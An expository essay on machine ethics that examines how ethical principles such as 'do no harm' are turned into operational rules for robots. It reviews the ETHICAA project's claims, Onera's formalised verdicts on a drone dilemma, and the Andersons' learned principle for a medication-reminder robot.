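# Operational ethical principles for robots and the limits of automated situation assessment

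## What a robot needs before it can follow an ethical principle

Robot ethics covers how people should build and use robots, and which rules a robot should follow when no human is overseeing it. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, call the second part "ethics for robots". They have in mind machines with some independence that can move about, gather information from their surroundings and speak with people, such as surgical assistants, home helps for the elderly and search-and-rescue robots.

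Ethical principles use general words such as "harm" and "respect". A designer must restate each principle in terms that a machine can detect and execute, and the robot must then determine from its sensors whether the restated principle applies to its situation. The French research project ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), which began in January 2014, counted both tasks among the field's major unsolved problems.

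### "Do no harm" as an instruction

Medical ethicists call "do no harm" the principle of nonmaleficence. Hutler and colleagues chose it as their test case because hardly anyone disputes it. They argue that a clinician who gives a task to a robot keeps the duties that came with the task, and so may use the robot only with good reason to believe that it will not breach them. They define the principle as requiring an agent to avoid directly causing harm to people within some scope of responsibility. It forbids killing one person to save five, and it treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics blurs that distinction by also forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

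To follow an instruction not to harm people, a robot needs a way to tell what counts as harm. In Hutler and colleagues' view, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a person's toe has done no harm, but a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly customer's cane may cause a serious injury, because the customer was leaning on it. One member of the team is therefore building a "harm ontology", a catalogue of harms in the form of a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes, then the people and their particular vulnerabilities, and the network links the attributes to the vulnerabilities. The system infers danger from the object and the person together. For example, a marble on the carpet is a hazard to a toddler, who might swallow it, but not to an adult.

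The catalogue also has to include non-physical harms, such as financial loss, distress, humiliation and damage to a reputation. Hutler and colleagues cite studies in which elderly patients grew as attached to robotic pets as to live animals, so a robot can hurt such a patient without touching them. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), a British standard on ethical harm from robots, similarly includes psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones.

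Engineers already have numerical limits for one narrow category of harm, collisions between robots and the workers who share their workspace. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes limits on impact, clamping force and surface pressure for each region of a simple body model. Depending on the risk, the limits are based on when pressure becomes painful or when swelling or a small bruise appears. A robot that can measure or predict contact forces can check these limits, but no equivalent figure exists for humiliation.

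Even a correct measurement of damage does not determine whether the robot should stop. A surgical robot has to cut the patient open, so a rule against breaking skin would forbid the operation. According to Hutler and colleagues, the robot must recognise that the planned incision is acceptable in this setting but a nick to an artery is not, so the rule needs an "unless" clause tied to the task.

The designer also has to decide which harms the robot is responsible for. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs can hardly be responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, though it might have to call the emergency number if it hears one. In Hutler and colleagues' view, a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound has caused the infection that follows, because it had taken on the task of removing the sponge. They think a robot may have to stop a small child from swallowing something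 but let a competent adult make a risky choice. They would leave some trade-offs, such as how much privacy to give up for facial recognition, to democratic institutions.

### From theory to action

Several steps separate an ethical theory from a robot's action. An *ethical theory* is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. An *ethical principle* is a general norm, such as "do no harm". A theory may support the norm, but the norm leaves open what to do in a particular case. An *operational principle* restates the norm so that a machine can check whether it applies and carry out what it requires.

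A care robot might have the rule "Stop the arm if a person is in its path and the predicted pressure on them exceeds the limit for that part of the body, unless the arm is holding a patient up." The "if" part contains two *conditions*, statements that are true or false of the situation. *Situation assessment* turns camera images and joint readings into a description that shows whether the conditions and the exception hold. If the description is that a hand is in the path, the predicted pressure is above the limit, and the arm is not holding a patient up, the robot stops the arm.

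Each step can fail on its own. The rule may be a poor version of the principle; this one, for example, ignores fright. The description of the situation may be wrong. There may also be a *rule conflict*, in which another rule applies, such as an order to fetch a patient's inhaler at once, and the robot cannot obey both. It then needs some further way to choose between them.

Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a report of the ETHICAA project, summarises these families for programmers.

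According to consequentialist theories, an agent should choose the option with the morally best consequences. In utilitarianism, the best-known version, the value of an outcome is everyone's welfare added together. A robot built to follow a consequentialist theory has to predict the outcomes of each option and put values on them.

Duty-based theories, also called deontological theories, judge an act by whether it respects the obligations and permissions that hold in the situation. For example, "Thou shalt not kill" forbids an act without mentioning its results. A robot that follows such a theory has to recognise what kind of act it is about to perform.

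Under virtue ethics, an agent should act and think in accordance with virtues such as wisdom, courage and justice. Boissier and colleagues note the old difficulty that opposite actions can each promote a different virtue.

### Machines that have to read the situation

A washing machine is an example of *automation*. It performs the same actions in the same order for a given input, and it needs almost no situation assessment because its designers have arranged its surroundings so that the sequence works. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) contrasts it with a scouting robot, which has to adapt to terrain that nobody described to it in advance and to new areas of interest as they appear. *Autonomy* in this engineering sense is a system's capacity to act on its own goals, perceptions and knowledge without outside intervention. The robot can still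 use only the information it has, in the time it has, and a human supervises it at some level. *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the closing white paper of the ETHICAA project, calls the phrase "autonomous car" a misuse of language because the car shows no will of its own.

Designers of an automated system judge the situation beforehand, but designers of an autonomous one leave part of that judgement to the machine, which can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is detecting a condition that does not hold, and a *false negative* is missing one that does. The white paper's example is the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. According to ETHICAA's account, written a few months later and before the official investigation had ended, the sensors detected her, but the software classed her as a harmless obstacle, like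 a plastic bag or dead leaves. Uber had set the software to ignore such obstacles because reacting to them made the ride jerky, and had accepted more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

Any rule that depends on an uncertain condition involves such a trade-off. ETHICAA describes a monitor for diabetic patients that detects its patient about to eat a chocolate. If it alerts the doctor every time, both patient and doctor will find it unbearable. If it ignores small lapses, someone has to decide at what point the danger is real. Elementary decision theory gives a formula for that threshold. Let p be the probability that the patient is in danger, F the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a missed emergency. Raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected harm of p × M. Raising the alarm therefore does less expected harm when p is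 greater than F / (F + M). If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should call the doctor when the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent.

Better sensors make both mistakes rarer, but they do not supply F and M, which express how much a patient's peace and privacy count against their health. ETHICAA warns against numbers of this kind, because figures with no basis in objective fact lead to comparisons between things that cannot be compared. The warning is fair, but the designer still has to set a threshold for the alarm, and any threshold implies a ratio between F and M.

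### What the ETHICAA project claimed

The ETHICAA project aimed to define what an autonomous machine would have to be to manage ethical conflicts. It brought together six French partners, including the aerospace research centre Onera and several computer science laboratories, and received 993,788 euros of public money, according to the French National Research Agency's project page, *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*.

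Belloni, Berger and colleagues first set out their case in June 2014, in *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*. They wrote that ethical principles are difficult to implement because automatic situation assessment is limited. Each case needs a contextual evaluation, they argued, and "general rules fail to apply". They added that there are numerous ethical frameworks, their term for ethical theories, and that none is "better" than the others.

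Seven months later, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) expanded the list in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*. They added a new first claim, that ethical theories are difficult to implement as operational principles. The point about situation assessment came second, now applied to operational principles and reworded as "General rules fail to assess a situation". The last claim was now about ethical principles rather than frameworks. There are many such principles and none is better than the others, so it is difficult to choose which one to implement.

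The 2015 wording is puzzling because a robot assesses situations through its perception, not its rules, which apply only afterwards. The sentence could mean that rules written in advance are too coarse for real cases, or that machines misread the cases to which good rules would apply. Which of these is the problem is a separate dispute. The claim that no principle is better than another is also stronger than the team needed. Disagreement among philosophers is enough to put a designer in difficulty, even if one of them is right.

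Both papers assert these points in a single introductory paragraph, without an experiment or a citation. Their main support is one later example: the law of war requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, which artificial perception can hardly do because many of the relevant features depend on context.

In the project's May 2015 roadmap, Boissier and colleagues argue that an artificial agent always decides using a model of the world and a criterion for choosing, and that nobody can always guarantee that the model is complete and accurate. The model therefore fails to capture some situations, such as a battlefield or a patient's suffering, which is hard for a medical system to gauge. In other situations the model captures the facts, but the criterion merges them. A trading program that combines financial gain and a product's ethical quality into one score will give equal ratings to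 two purchases that a human observer would rate differently. Better sensing would not fix this second problem, so the argument supports the claim about translating theories at least as well as the claim about situation assessment. In a passage on autonomous weapons in its 2018 white paper, ETHICAA wrote that understanding a situation automatically from mathematical models seemed out of reach for the moment.

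### Four cases and a proposal

The two papers work through four imagined cases:

- A self-driving car on a two-lane road sees another car charging at it, and must either stay in its lane and be hit or swerve towards oncoming traffic and risk an accident for which it would be responsible.
- A failing drone has to crash either on an outpost where its operator's relatives are or on a small village, and the operator can overrule its choice.
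- A scheduling assistant has to settle a meeting time with other people's assistants while hiding from one of those people why its user is busy, and may have to lie.
- A monitor that reports a diabetic patient's eating to a distant physician hears from the patient that they want sweets for once, and must decide whether to pass that on.

Some of these cases are more relevant to the claims than others. The car and the drone do have trouble with assessment, because their models may be too incomplete to tell the options apart. The assistant and the monitor already have the information they need from their users, but each is supposed to do two things that conflict, and perfect perception would not resolve that conflict.

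To avoid hard-wired behaviour, Belloni and colleagues planned a framework that would let a machine evaluate each situation in context. The machine would represent several ethical principles and its assessment of the situation, detect conflicts between the principles, and combine them to reach a decision. If the principles conflicted, it might postpone the decision, pass it to another agent, drop a goal or look for more data. In 2014 the team proposed to score the framework by the share of known conflicts it detected, by how far the system strayed from its goal and which principles it broke, and by how well human experts thought it explained itself. None of these scores would measure whether the machine had described the situation correctly.

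That omission matters because a robot must perceive more to evaluate in context than to follow a fixed rule. A rule names its conditions, and the robot only has to check those. Context, as ETHICAA defined it in 2018, includes the history of the situation, the social norms around it, the ties between the people involved and the time left to act. The white paper concedes that no machine can identify all of this and that researchers who model ethics almost always reduce the context to the situation at hand. In the drone case, the machine would have to know whose relatives are at the outpost, which none of the aircraft's sensors report.

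## Three ethical theories written as formulas: the drone dilemma

ETHICAA planned a machine that would judge its options by several ethical principles. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, three researchers at Onera, the project's aerospace partner, tried to work out how a machine could compute such judgements. Their paper *Embedded ethics* (2018) writes three ethical theories as formulas and applies them to a military drone that can protect either some civilians or a factory. It revises a model from their 2016 paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*.

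The drone in the example starts with a complete and correct description of its situation, so any remaining difficulty comes from turning the theories into formulas. The example therefore tests ETHICAA's claim that ethical theories are difficult to implement as operational principles, separately from its claim about situation assessment.

The three theories are utilitarian ethics, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect, which deals with acts that have both good and bad effects. Bonnemains and colleagues left out virtue ethics, partly because virtue shows only over time, so one generous act does not make an agent generous. They also decided against a plain list of rules because rules can conflict. Ranking the rules sometimes resolves the conflict. For example, a motorway may have a minimum speed of 80 km/h and a limit of 30 km/h on black ice, and a car can give the ice rule priority.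 But they argue that no such ranking can resolve a dilemma.

### Facts, decisions, events and consequences

A *fact* in the model is a variable with two opposite values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". A *world state* is a list of facts. A *decision* is the agent's choice to act or do nothing, and an *event* is something that happens and changes the world.

Two functions connect decisions, events and world states. *Event* takes a decision and returns the event it leads to. *Consequence* takes that event and the current world state and returns the new world state.

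Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate this with the footbridge version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent is on a bridge with a man heavy enough to stop the trolley if he falls in front of it. At the start, all six are alive. If the agent decides to push the man, the event is "the trolley hits the man", and in the new state he is dead and the five are alive. If the agent decides to do nothing, the trolley hits the five and the man lives.

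The model separates decisions from events so that it can cover inaction. A program that reasons only about actions has trouble representing a choice to do nothing while something else happens, as in the footbridge dilemma, where five people die if the agent does nothing.

Each ethical theory is then another function that takes a decision and the initial state and returns a verdict. The verdict is *acceptable* if the decision violates none of the theory's principles, *unacceptable* if it violates at least one, and *undetermined* if the machine cannot establish whether it violates any.

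### The drone's two options

According to intelligence reports, an automated missile launcher is set to attack an allied ammunition factory of great strategic value. An allied drone is on its way to destroy the launcher. Before the drone arrives, a missile takes off towards a supply shed near civilians.

The drone can put itself in the missile's path. This saves the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher can then attack the factory. Alternatively, the drone can pursue its goal and destroy the launcher. This protects the factory, but the missile hits the shed and harms people.

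Four facts describe the situation:

| Fact | At the start | If the drone interposes itself | If the drone pursues its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: the humans | safe | safe | harmed |
| d: the drone | undamaged | destroyed | undamaged |
| o: the objective, destroying the launcher | not reached | not reached | reached |
| s: the strategic factory | undamaged | threatened | undamaged |

A plain letter stands for the good value of a fact and ¬ marks the bad one, so h means "humans safe" and ¬h means "humans harmed". The designers label each fact in an outcome as positive or negative from the agent's point of view. Interposing leads to one positive fact, {h}, and three negative facts, {¬d, ¬o, ¬s}. Pursuing the goal leads to three positive facts, {d, o, s}, and one negative fact, {¬h}.

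Bonnemains and colleagues include only facts whose values depend on the decision, so the last two columns differ in every row. The number of civilians, the severity of their injuries and the value of the factory do not appear anywhere.

### The utilitarian verdict

The utilitarian function compares outcomes. Let a > b mean that the agent prefers fact a to fact b, and A ≻ B that it prefers the whole set of facts A to the set B. One decision is better than another if two conditions hold:

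- Positive(first outcome) ≻ Positive(second outcome)
- Negative(first outcome) ≻ Negative(second outcome)

One decision is better than another if it brings both the greater good and the lesser evil. The better decision is then acceptable and the other unacceptable. If neither is better, both are undetermined. With more than two options, an option is acceptable only if it is better than all the others, and unacceptable if any other option is better than it.

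For the drone, the condition on positive facts is {h} ≻ {d, o, s}, which means that safe civilians are preferable to an intact drone, a destroyed launcher and an intact factory. The four facts contain no numbers that could show whether this condition holds. If the designers treat people and equipment as incomparable, neither set is preferable to the other, and the utilitarian verdict on both options is undetermined.

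To get an answer, Bonnemains and colleagues sort the facts into two *fields*, humans and goods, and rank humans above goods. The agent prefers any positive fact about humans to any positive fact about goods, so h > d, h > o and h > s. For negative facts the order reverses, because losing goods is less bad than harming people: ¬d > ¬h, ¬o > ¬h and ¬s > ¬h. Both conditions now favour interposing, so interposing becomes acceptable and pursuing the goal becomes unacceptable.

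The designers' manual ranking of the two fields therefore decides the result. The team concedes that even the smallest fact in the higher field outweighs anything in the lower one, so a minor injury would outweigh the loss of every ammunition factory in the country. The factory counts only as goods, although people presumably work there.

Unlike textbook utilitarianism, the Onera model only ranks facts and doesn't add up their values, in keeping with ETHICAA's distrust of made-up numbers. It therefore cannot weigh a large gain against a small increase in harm. If an option does far more good than its rival but slightly more evil, it fails one of the two conditions, and the machine gets no verdict.

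### The duty-based verdict

The duty-based function ignores outcomes and looks up whether the decision is good, neutral or bad by nature. The decision is acceptable unless it is bad.

For the drone, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both decisions are good, so both are acceptable. The formula is trivial, and all the moral judgement is in the label "good". The team admits that it cannot readily say how a machine would assign such labels. For instance, reporting a criminal to the authorities may need a different label from reporting someone in 1945. Inaction is even harder to label. If a robot witnesses one person lying to another, it is unclear whether doing nothing is bad.

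In the 2016 version, Bonnemains and colleagues allowed a fourth label, "undetermined", for when the agent lacked the information to judge a decision's nature, and the verdict was then undetermined too. The 2018 version has only three labels, so a designer who is unsure has to pick one of them. A different designer might well label it bad to fly on while a missile hits civilians. Pursuing the goal would then be unacceptable under both duty-based ethics and double effect, which use the same label.

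### The verdict under double effect

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used this kind of reasoning to explain when a person may kill in self-defence. In its usual form, it permits an act with a foreseeable bad effect if the act itself is good or neutral, the agent does not intend the bad effect either as an end or as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Bonnemains and colleagues included it because it can separate decisions that the other two theories cannot, and because the laws of war use it. They turn it into three rules:

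- *Deontological rule.* The decision must be good or neutral, by the same label as in duty-based ethics.
- *Collateral damage rule.* No negative fact may be the means to a positive one. The team writes n ⊢ F p for "the occurrence of n brings about p at some later time, in every possible future", where F stands for "finally". The rule requires that this hold for no negative fact n and positive fact p in the outcome.
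- *Proportionality rule.* The set of negative facts must be proportionate to the set of positive ones. The team writes n ⊏ p for "n is proportionate to p", meaning that n is less important than p or about equally important.

A decision is acceptable if it satisfies all three. The rules contain no term for intention, which is central to the traditional doctrine. Instead, the team assumes that the agent never wishes for a negative fact. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had already automated several increasingly strong versions of the doctrine in a first-order modal logic. They used this implementation to simulate scenarios that psychologists had put to human subjects, and proposed adding it as a checking layer to any existing AI system that exposes a few parameters of its model.

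So far, proportionality in the Onera rules holds only between single facts. The drone's outcomes have several facts, so the designers offer two ways to compare sets. Under *EachForOne*, every negative fact must be proportionate to at least one positive fact. Under *OneForEach*, every positive fact must have at least one negative fact that is proportionate to it.

Interposing passes the deontological rule because the designers labelled it good. It also passes the proportionality rule under both methods, because the designers assume that losing the drone, missing the objective and endangering the factory are each proportionate to keeping the civilians safe. It fails the collateral damage rule because they describe the drone's destruction as what saves the civilians (¬d ⊢ F h), which makes a negative fact the means to a positive one. Interposing is therefore judged unacceptable.

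Pursuing the goal passes the deontological rule for the same reason. It passes the collateral damage rule because harming the civilians does nothing to preserve the drone, destroy the launcher or protect the factory. For proportionality, the designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, ¬h ⊏ s. This satisfies EachForOne because harm to the civilians is the only negative fact, and saving the factory is a positive fact that matches it. OneForEach also requires harm to the civilians to be proportionate to keeping the drone intact, which the designers deny. Pursuing the goal is therefore acceptable under EachForOne but not under OneForEach.

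| Decision | Utilitarian, fields not ranked | Utilitarian, humans above goods | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose itself | undetermined | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Pursue its goal | undetermined | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable (EachForOne) or unacceptable (OneForEach) |

So a drone that follows utilitarian ethics with ranked fields should shield the civilians, and one that follows the doctrine of double effect must not. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one theory alone is not enough, and mention voting and game theory as possible ways to compare the verdicts.

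### Small changes that reverse a verdict

The ban on self-sacrifice is the oddest result in the table, and the team doubts it, asking whether we should not expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. The ban depends on two entries, one classing the drone's destruction as a negative fact and the other classing it as the means of saving the civilians.

If the designers regarded the drone as expendable and took ¬d off the list of negative facts, the remaining harms would be the missed objective and the threat to the factory. Neither causes the civilians to be safe, so interposing would satisfy all three rules.

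The designers could also dispute the causal claim. The missile stops because the drone is in its way, and the civilians would be just as safe if the drone survived the impact. This suggests that the drone's destruction is a side effect and not the means of saving them. The model cannot express this difference because it has no fact for "the drone is in the missile's path".

A general test for causes would help here, but the obvious one, that A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A, is unreliable. ETHICAA gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who take turns throwing stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so by this test Suzy did not break the bottle. Similarly, if a second drone was ready to block the missile, the test implies that the first drone did not save anyone.

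The choice between EachForOne and OneForEach decides whether the drone may let civilians come to harm. In the 2016 paper, Bonnemains and colleagues explain the two methods, under different names, with a character called Sam who wants a candy. If Sam steals it, he will feel guilty, which he considers proportionate to the candy, but he will also be punished, which he considers too much. Under EachForOne, the theft is unacceptable because no benefit is proportionate to the punishment. Under OneForEach, it is acceptable because the candy is the only benefit and Sam's guilt is proportionate to it. OneForEach is therefore the more lenient method in Sam's case, although it is the stricter one in the drone dilemma.

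Neither method captures what people ordinarily mean by proportion. Under EachForOne, one large benefit can excuse any number of harms, as long as each harm is small enough. More strangely, under OneForEach an additional benefit can make an acceptable option unacceptable. In the drone case, pursuing the goal would pass if an intact factory were the only benefit, but it fails because the drone also survives. It is hard to see why the drone's survival should make harming the civilians less acceptable.

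The assumption that harm to civilians is proportionate to saving the factory also fits badly with the utilitarian calculation, in which any fact about humans outranks any fact about goods. The two do not formally contradict each other, because the utilitarian ranking compares good facts with good and bad with bad, while proportionality compares bad facts with good ones. But a designer who applied the same priority to both would deny that ¬h ⊏ s. Pursuing the goal would then be unacceptable under both methods, and double effect would rule out everything the drone can do.

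Something similar happens on the footbridge. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues compared it with the original trolley problem, in which the agent can switch the trolley to a track with one person on it:

| Decision | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Do nothing (switch case) | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
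| Push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Do nothing (footbridge) | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

The utilitarian function treats the two cases alike because the numbers of deaths are the same. Double effect distinguishes them, as many people do, because the man's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, while the death of the person on the side track is not. But it also rules out doing nothing on the footbridge, because five deaths are not proportionate to one life saved, so the agent has no acceptable option. Philosophers mostly use the doctrine to decide whether someone may act despite a bad side effect, and it can rule out every choice when it is also applied to inaction.

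### What the drone has to know already

The model assumes that the agent knows all its possible decisions and all their effects, that every fact is certain, and that every human life has equal value. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that real effects are often uncertain or unexpected.

The team's scenario is less certain than its formulas. The launcher is only "likely" to attack the factory, and the team notes that the civilians' lives may not be in danger, but the calculation treats "factory threatened" and "humans harmed" as simply true. A one-in-ten chance of injuring somebody and a near-certainty of killing twenty people would both count as ¬h. Because the model cannot represent probabilities, the drone could not use the kind of threshold at which a patient monitor calls the doctor.

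The list of decisions also has to be complete. A drone that could request that a second aircraft deal with the launcher might escape the dilemma, but only if someone had listed that option. Two-valued facts also lose information. A destroyed drone will never reach its objective, which is worse than not having reached it yet. The team suggests that a third value, "compromised", would be more realistic.

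The calculation starts only once the machine has detected a dilemma, a step the 2018 paper leaves aside. Later that year, ETHICAA proposed a test in a white paper that Bonnemains and Tessier helped write. Under this test, a situation is a dilemma if every possible decision is unsatisfactory. A decision is unsatisfactory if it has at least one negative consequence or is bad in itself, as a lie may be even when it turns out well. A robot could use the test to reserve its ethical reasoning for situations that need it, or to alert its operator.

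By this test the drone faces a dilemma, since both options have a negative consequence. But if it fails to detect the civilians near the shed, pursuing the goal appears to have no negative consequence, so the drone finds no dilemma and flies on without consulting any ethical theory. ETHICAA warns of this kind of miss. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Almost any action uses up fuel or time, and if the designers list that use as a negative fact, the robot will find a dilemma in almost every decision.

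Time is also a problem for a drone with a missile in the air. ETHICAA notes that this kind of automated reasoning is far too slow for many machines, and that a machine may spend so long computing an ethical decision that it never makes one. One remedy is to compute the verdicts beforehand and load them into the robot as a decision tree, but this fails in situations that nobody foresaw.

### What the formulas achieve

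Bonnemains and colleagues call their formulas their own interpretations of the theories and spend much of the paper's discussion listing the subjective choices in the formulas. They defend the formal approach on the grounds that it "enables subjectivity to be identified and located more precisely" than ordinary language does.

The drone case suggests that writing ethical theories as formulas can help expose subjective choices. An officer who calls an attack "proportionate" may be relying on a ranking of lives over equipment, a belief about causes and a way of adding up harms, without separating them. The model lists each one separately, so a critic can reject ¬h ⊏ s, keep everything else and see which verdicts change. Choices about what to leave out are harder to spot. The model omits the number of civilians, for example, and no symbol marks the omission. Identifying a subjective choice also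 does not settle who should make it or how.

As for ETHICAA's claim, the theories were written as formulas, and a computer could evaluate them easily. But the drone would execute a theory plus a set of entries that the theory does not supply. If those entries were the same everywhere, designers could settle them once and install them. The team says that proportionality, at least, cannot be fixed in advance, because it "mainly depends on situation assessment". Utilitarian preferences also depend on context. In Bonnemains and colleagues' example, a person may accept some pain to stop a crystal glass from falling but refuse to cut a finger to get back a ring. A robot in the field would therefore have to assess both the facts and their moral weight, both of which the model takes as given.

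The group next turned to explaining the verdicts. ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome* is a proposal for a doctoral project, with a 2019 reference number and Tessier and Saurel as intended supervisors. It calls for a method of justifying each verdict to a robot's operator or designer. Such justification is described as essential when the theories disagree about a decision or when one theory gives several decisions the same verdict, and both happen in the drone dilemma. The proposal also includes plans for experiments with people acting as robot operators. Tessier has continued to work on modelling ethical theories, according to a 2025 profile by the Dutch think tank HCSS, and sits on France's national committee for digital ethics and its defence ethics committee.

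## A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts: the medication-reminder robot

In the drone example, Onera's designers themselves decided that humans rank above goods and that harm to civilians is proportionate to saving a factory. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead wrote a program that infers such weightings from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Their main application is a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine.

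### Several duties instead of one theory

Anderson and Anderson argue in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) that every theory built on a single absolute duty has exceptions. They start instead from the *prima facie duties* of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, each of which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. In medicine, the relevant duties include preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The approach combines elements of consequentialist and duty-based theories, since only the first two of these duties concern consequences.

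Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty prevails. He believed thoughtful people could judge this in each particular case, but that does not help a robot. The Andersons address this by collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program generalise from them.

In *MedEthEx* (2006), they described their first system, a prototype that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) reports that the program learned to recommend challenging a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree, or severely violate the duty to do good.

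MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. Its successor, GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), works out the duties and their scales in a dialogue with an ethicist.

### From verdicts to inequalities

Suppose a robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and the patient refuses. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or notify no one. The ethicist describes these options by their *ethically relevant features*, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimise or maximise it, and each option gets a whole number for each duty. The number is positive if the option satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and zero if it does neither.

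Anderson and Anderson give the simplest example in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. If skipping the medicine would harm the patient, notifying scores (1, −1), because it satisfies the duty to minimise harm by one degree and violates the duty to respect autonomy by one degree. Not notifying scores (−1, 1). GenEth subtracts the second pair from the first and gets (2, −2). The ethicist says notifying is right, so (2, −2) becomes a *positive case*. The reverse subtraction gives (−2, 2), a *negative case*, which the finished principle must reject.

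A principle in GenEth is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference between two options for every duty, and one option is preferable to the other if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause. The minimums start at their lowest values, so every case passes, including the negative ones. GenEth then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method of learning logical rules from positive and negative examples. It raises the minimums step by step until no negative case passes. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause that the case satisfies.

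The Andersons built their reminder principle mainly from three cases. The scores are for minimising harm, maximising benefit and respecting autonomy, in that order:

| If the patient skips the medicine | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they come to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | notify |
| they lose a small benefit, such as some comfort | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | do not notify |
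| they lose a large benefit, such as relief from debilitating symptoms | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | notify |

Most of these columns came from the dialogue. In the second case the preferred option had less benefit, so GenEth proposed a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejected that duty. The program then prompted for another feature that would favour leaving the patient alone, and the ethicist entered autonomy. The third case had the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict. GenEth flagged the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by widening the scale for benefit from one degree in each direction to two.

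In the resulting principle, notifying is preferable if at least one of these clauses holds, where Δ is the difference between the two options' scores for a duty:

- Δ minimise harm ≥ 1
- Δ maximise benefit ≥ 3
- Δ minimise harm ≥ −1, Δ maximise benefit ≥ −3 and Δ respect autonomy ≥ −1

The small-benefit case, (0, 2, −2), satisfies none of the three clauses. The reverse comparison, (0, −2, 2), satisfies the third, so not notifying is preferable. Under this principle, the robot should report a refusal if it risks harm or gives up a large benefit, and otherwise respect it.

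### A change of one point

If someone overestimates the small benefit by one degree, the verdict changes to "notify". The table gives the two options opposite scores, so the benefit score for notifying rises from 1 to 2 while the score for not notifying falls from −1 to −2, and the difference between them grows from 2 to 4. Adding one degree of harm where there was none has the same effect.

Raising the benefit of notifying alone from 1 to 2 makes the difference 3, which satisfies the second clause. But the reverse comparison, (0, −3, 2), still satisfies the third clause, so each option is preferable to the other. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, treat such a result as a tie, in which the principle gives no reason to choose either option.

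Liao and colleagues also describe a larger version for an eldercare robot, with six possible actions, seven duties and a principle of ten clauses. The robot ranks its actions by comparing them in pairs, then carries out the highest-ranked one. The table shows the scores when the medicine is due, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused and the battery is full. It omits two duties, on which every action scores zero.

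| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn that it will notify someone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

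Warning the patient wins because it scores one point higher than notifying on autonomy and the same on everything else. If notifying's score for minimising harm were 2 ("much") instead of 1 ("some"), notifying would be the strict winner, and the robot would report the patient without a warning. This is because, under one clause of the principle, one extra point on harm is enough for an action to win, however badly it does on autonomy.

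Other one-point changes matter less. If notifying scores −1 on autonomy instead of −2, the two actions tie. If notifying scores 0 on doing good instead of −1, the robot still warns first.

A flip can be appropriate, because a more serious danger may well justify calling a nurse at once. But the robot has to get the scores right, and on a five-step scale the smallest possible error is a full step, such as the one between "some" and "much".

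### Who supplies the scores

In an early prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, a human overseer made the hardest judgements. Anderson and Anderson explain that the overseer entered the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to disappear. The robot then raised or lowered the scores as the hours passed.

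The Andersons illustrate the approach with EthEl, an imagined robot in an assisted living facility. A resident in the middle of a conversation puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts the delay. Later he ignores a second reminder. By now a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so EthEl fetches a nurse. The resident's behaviour has hardly changed, and EthEl responds differently mainly because of the doctor's information.

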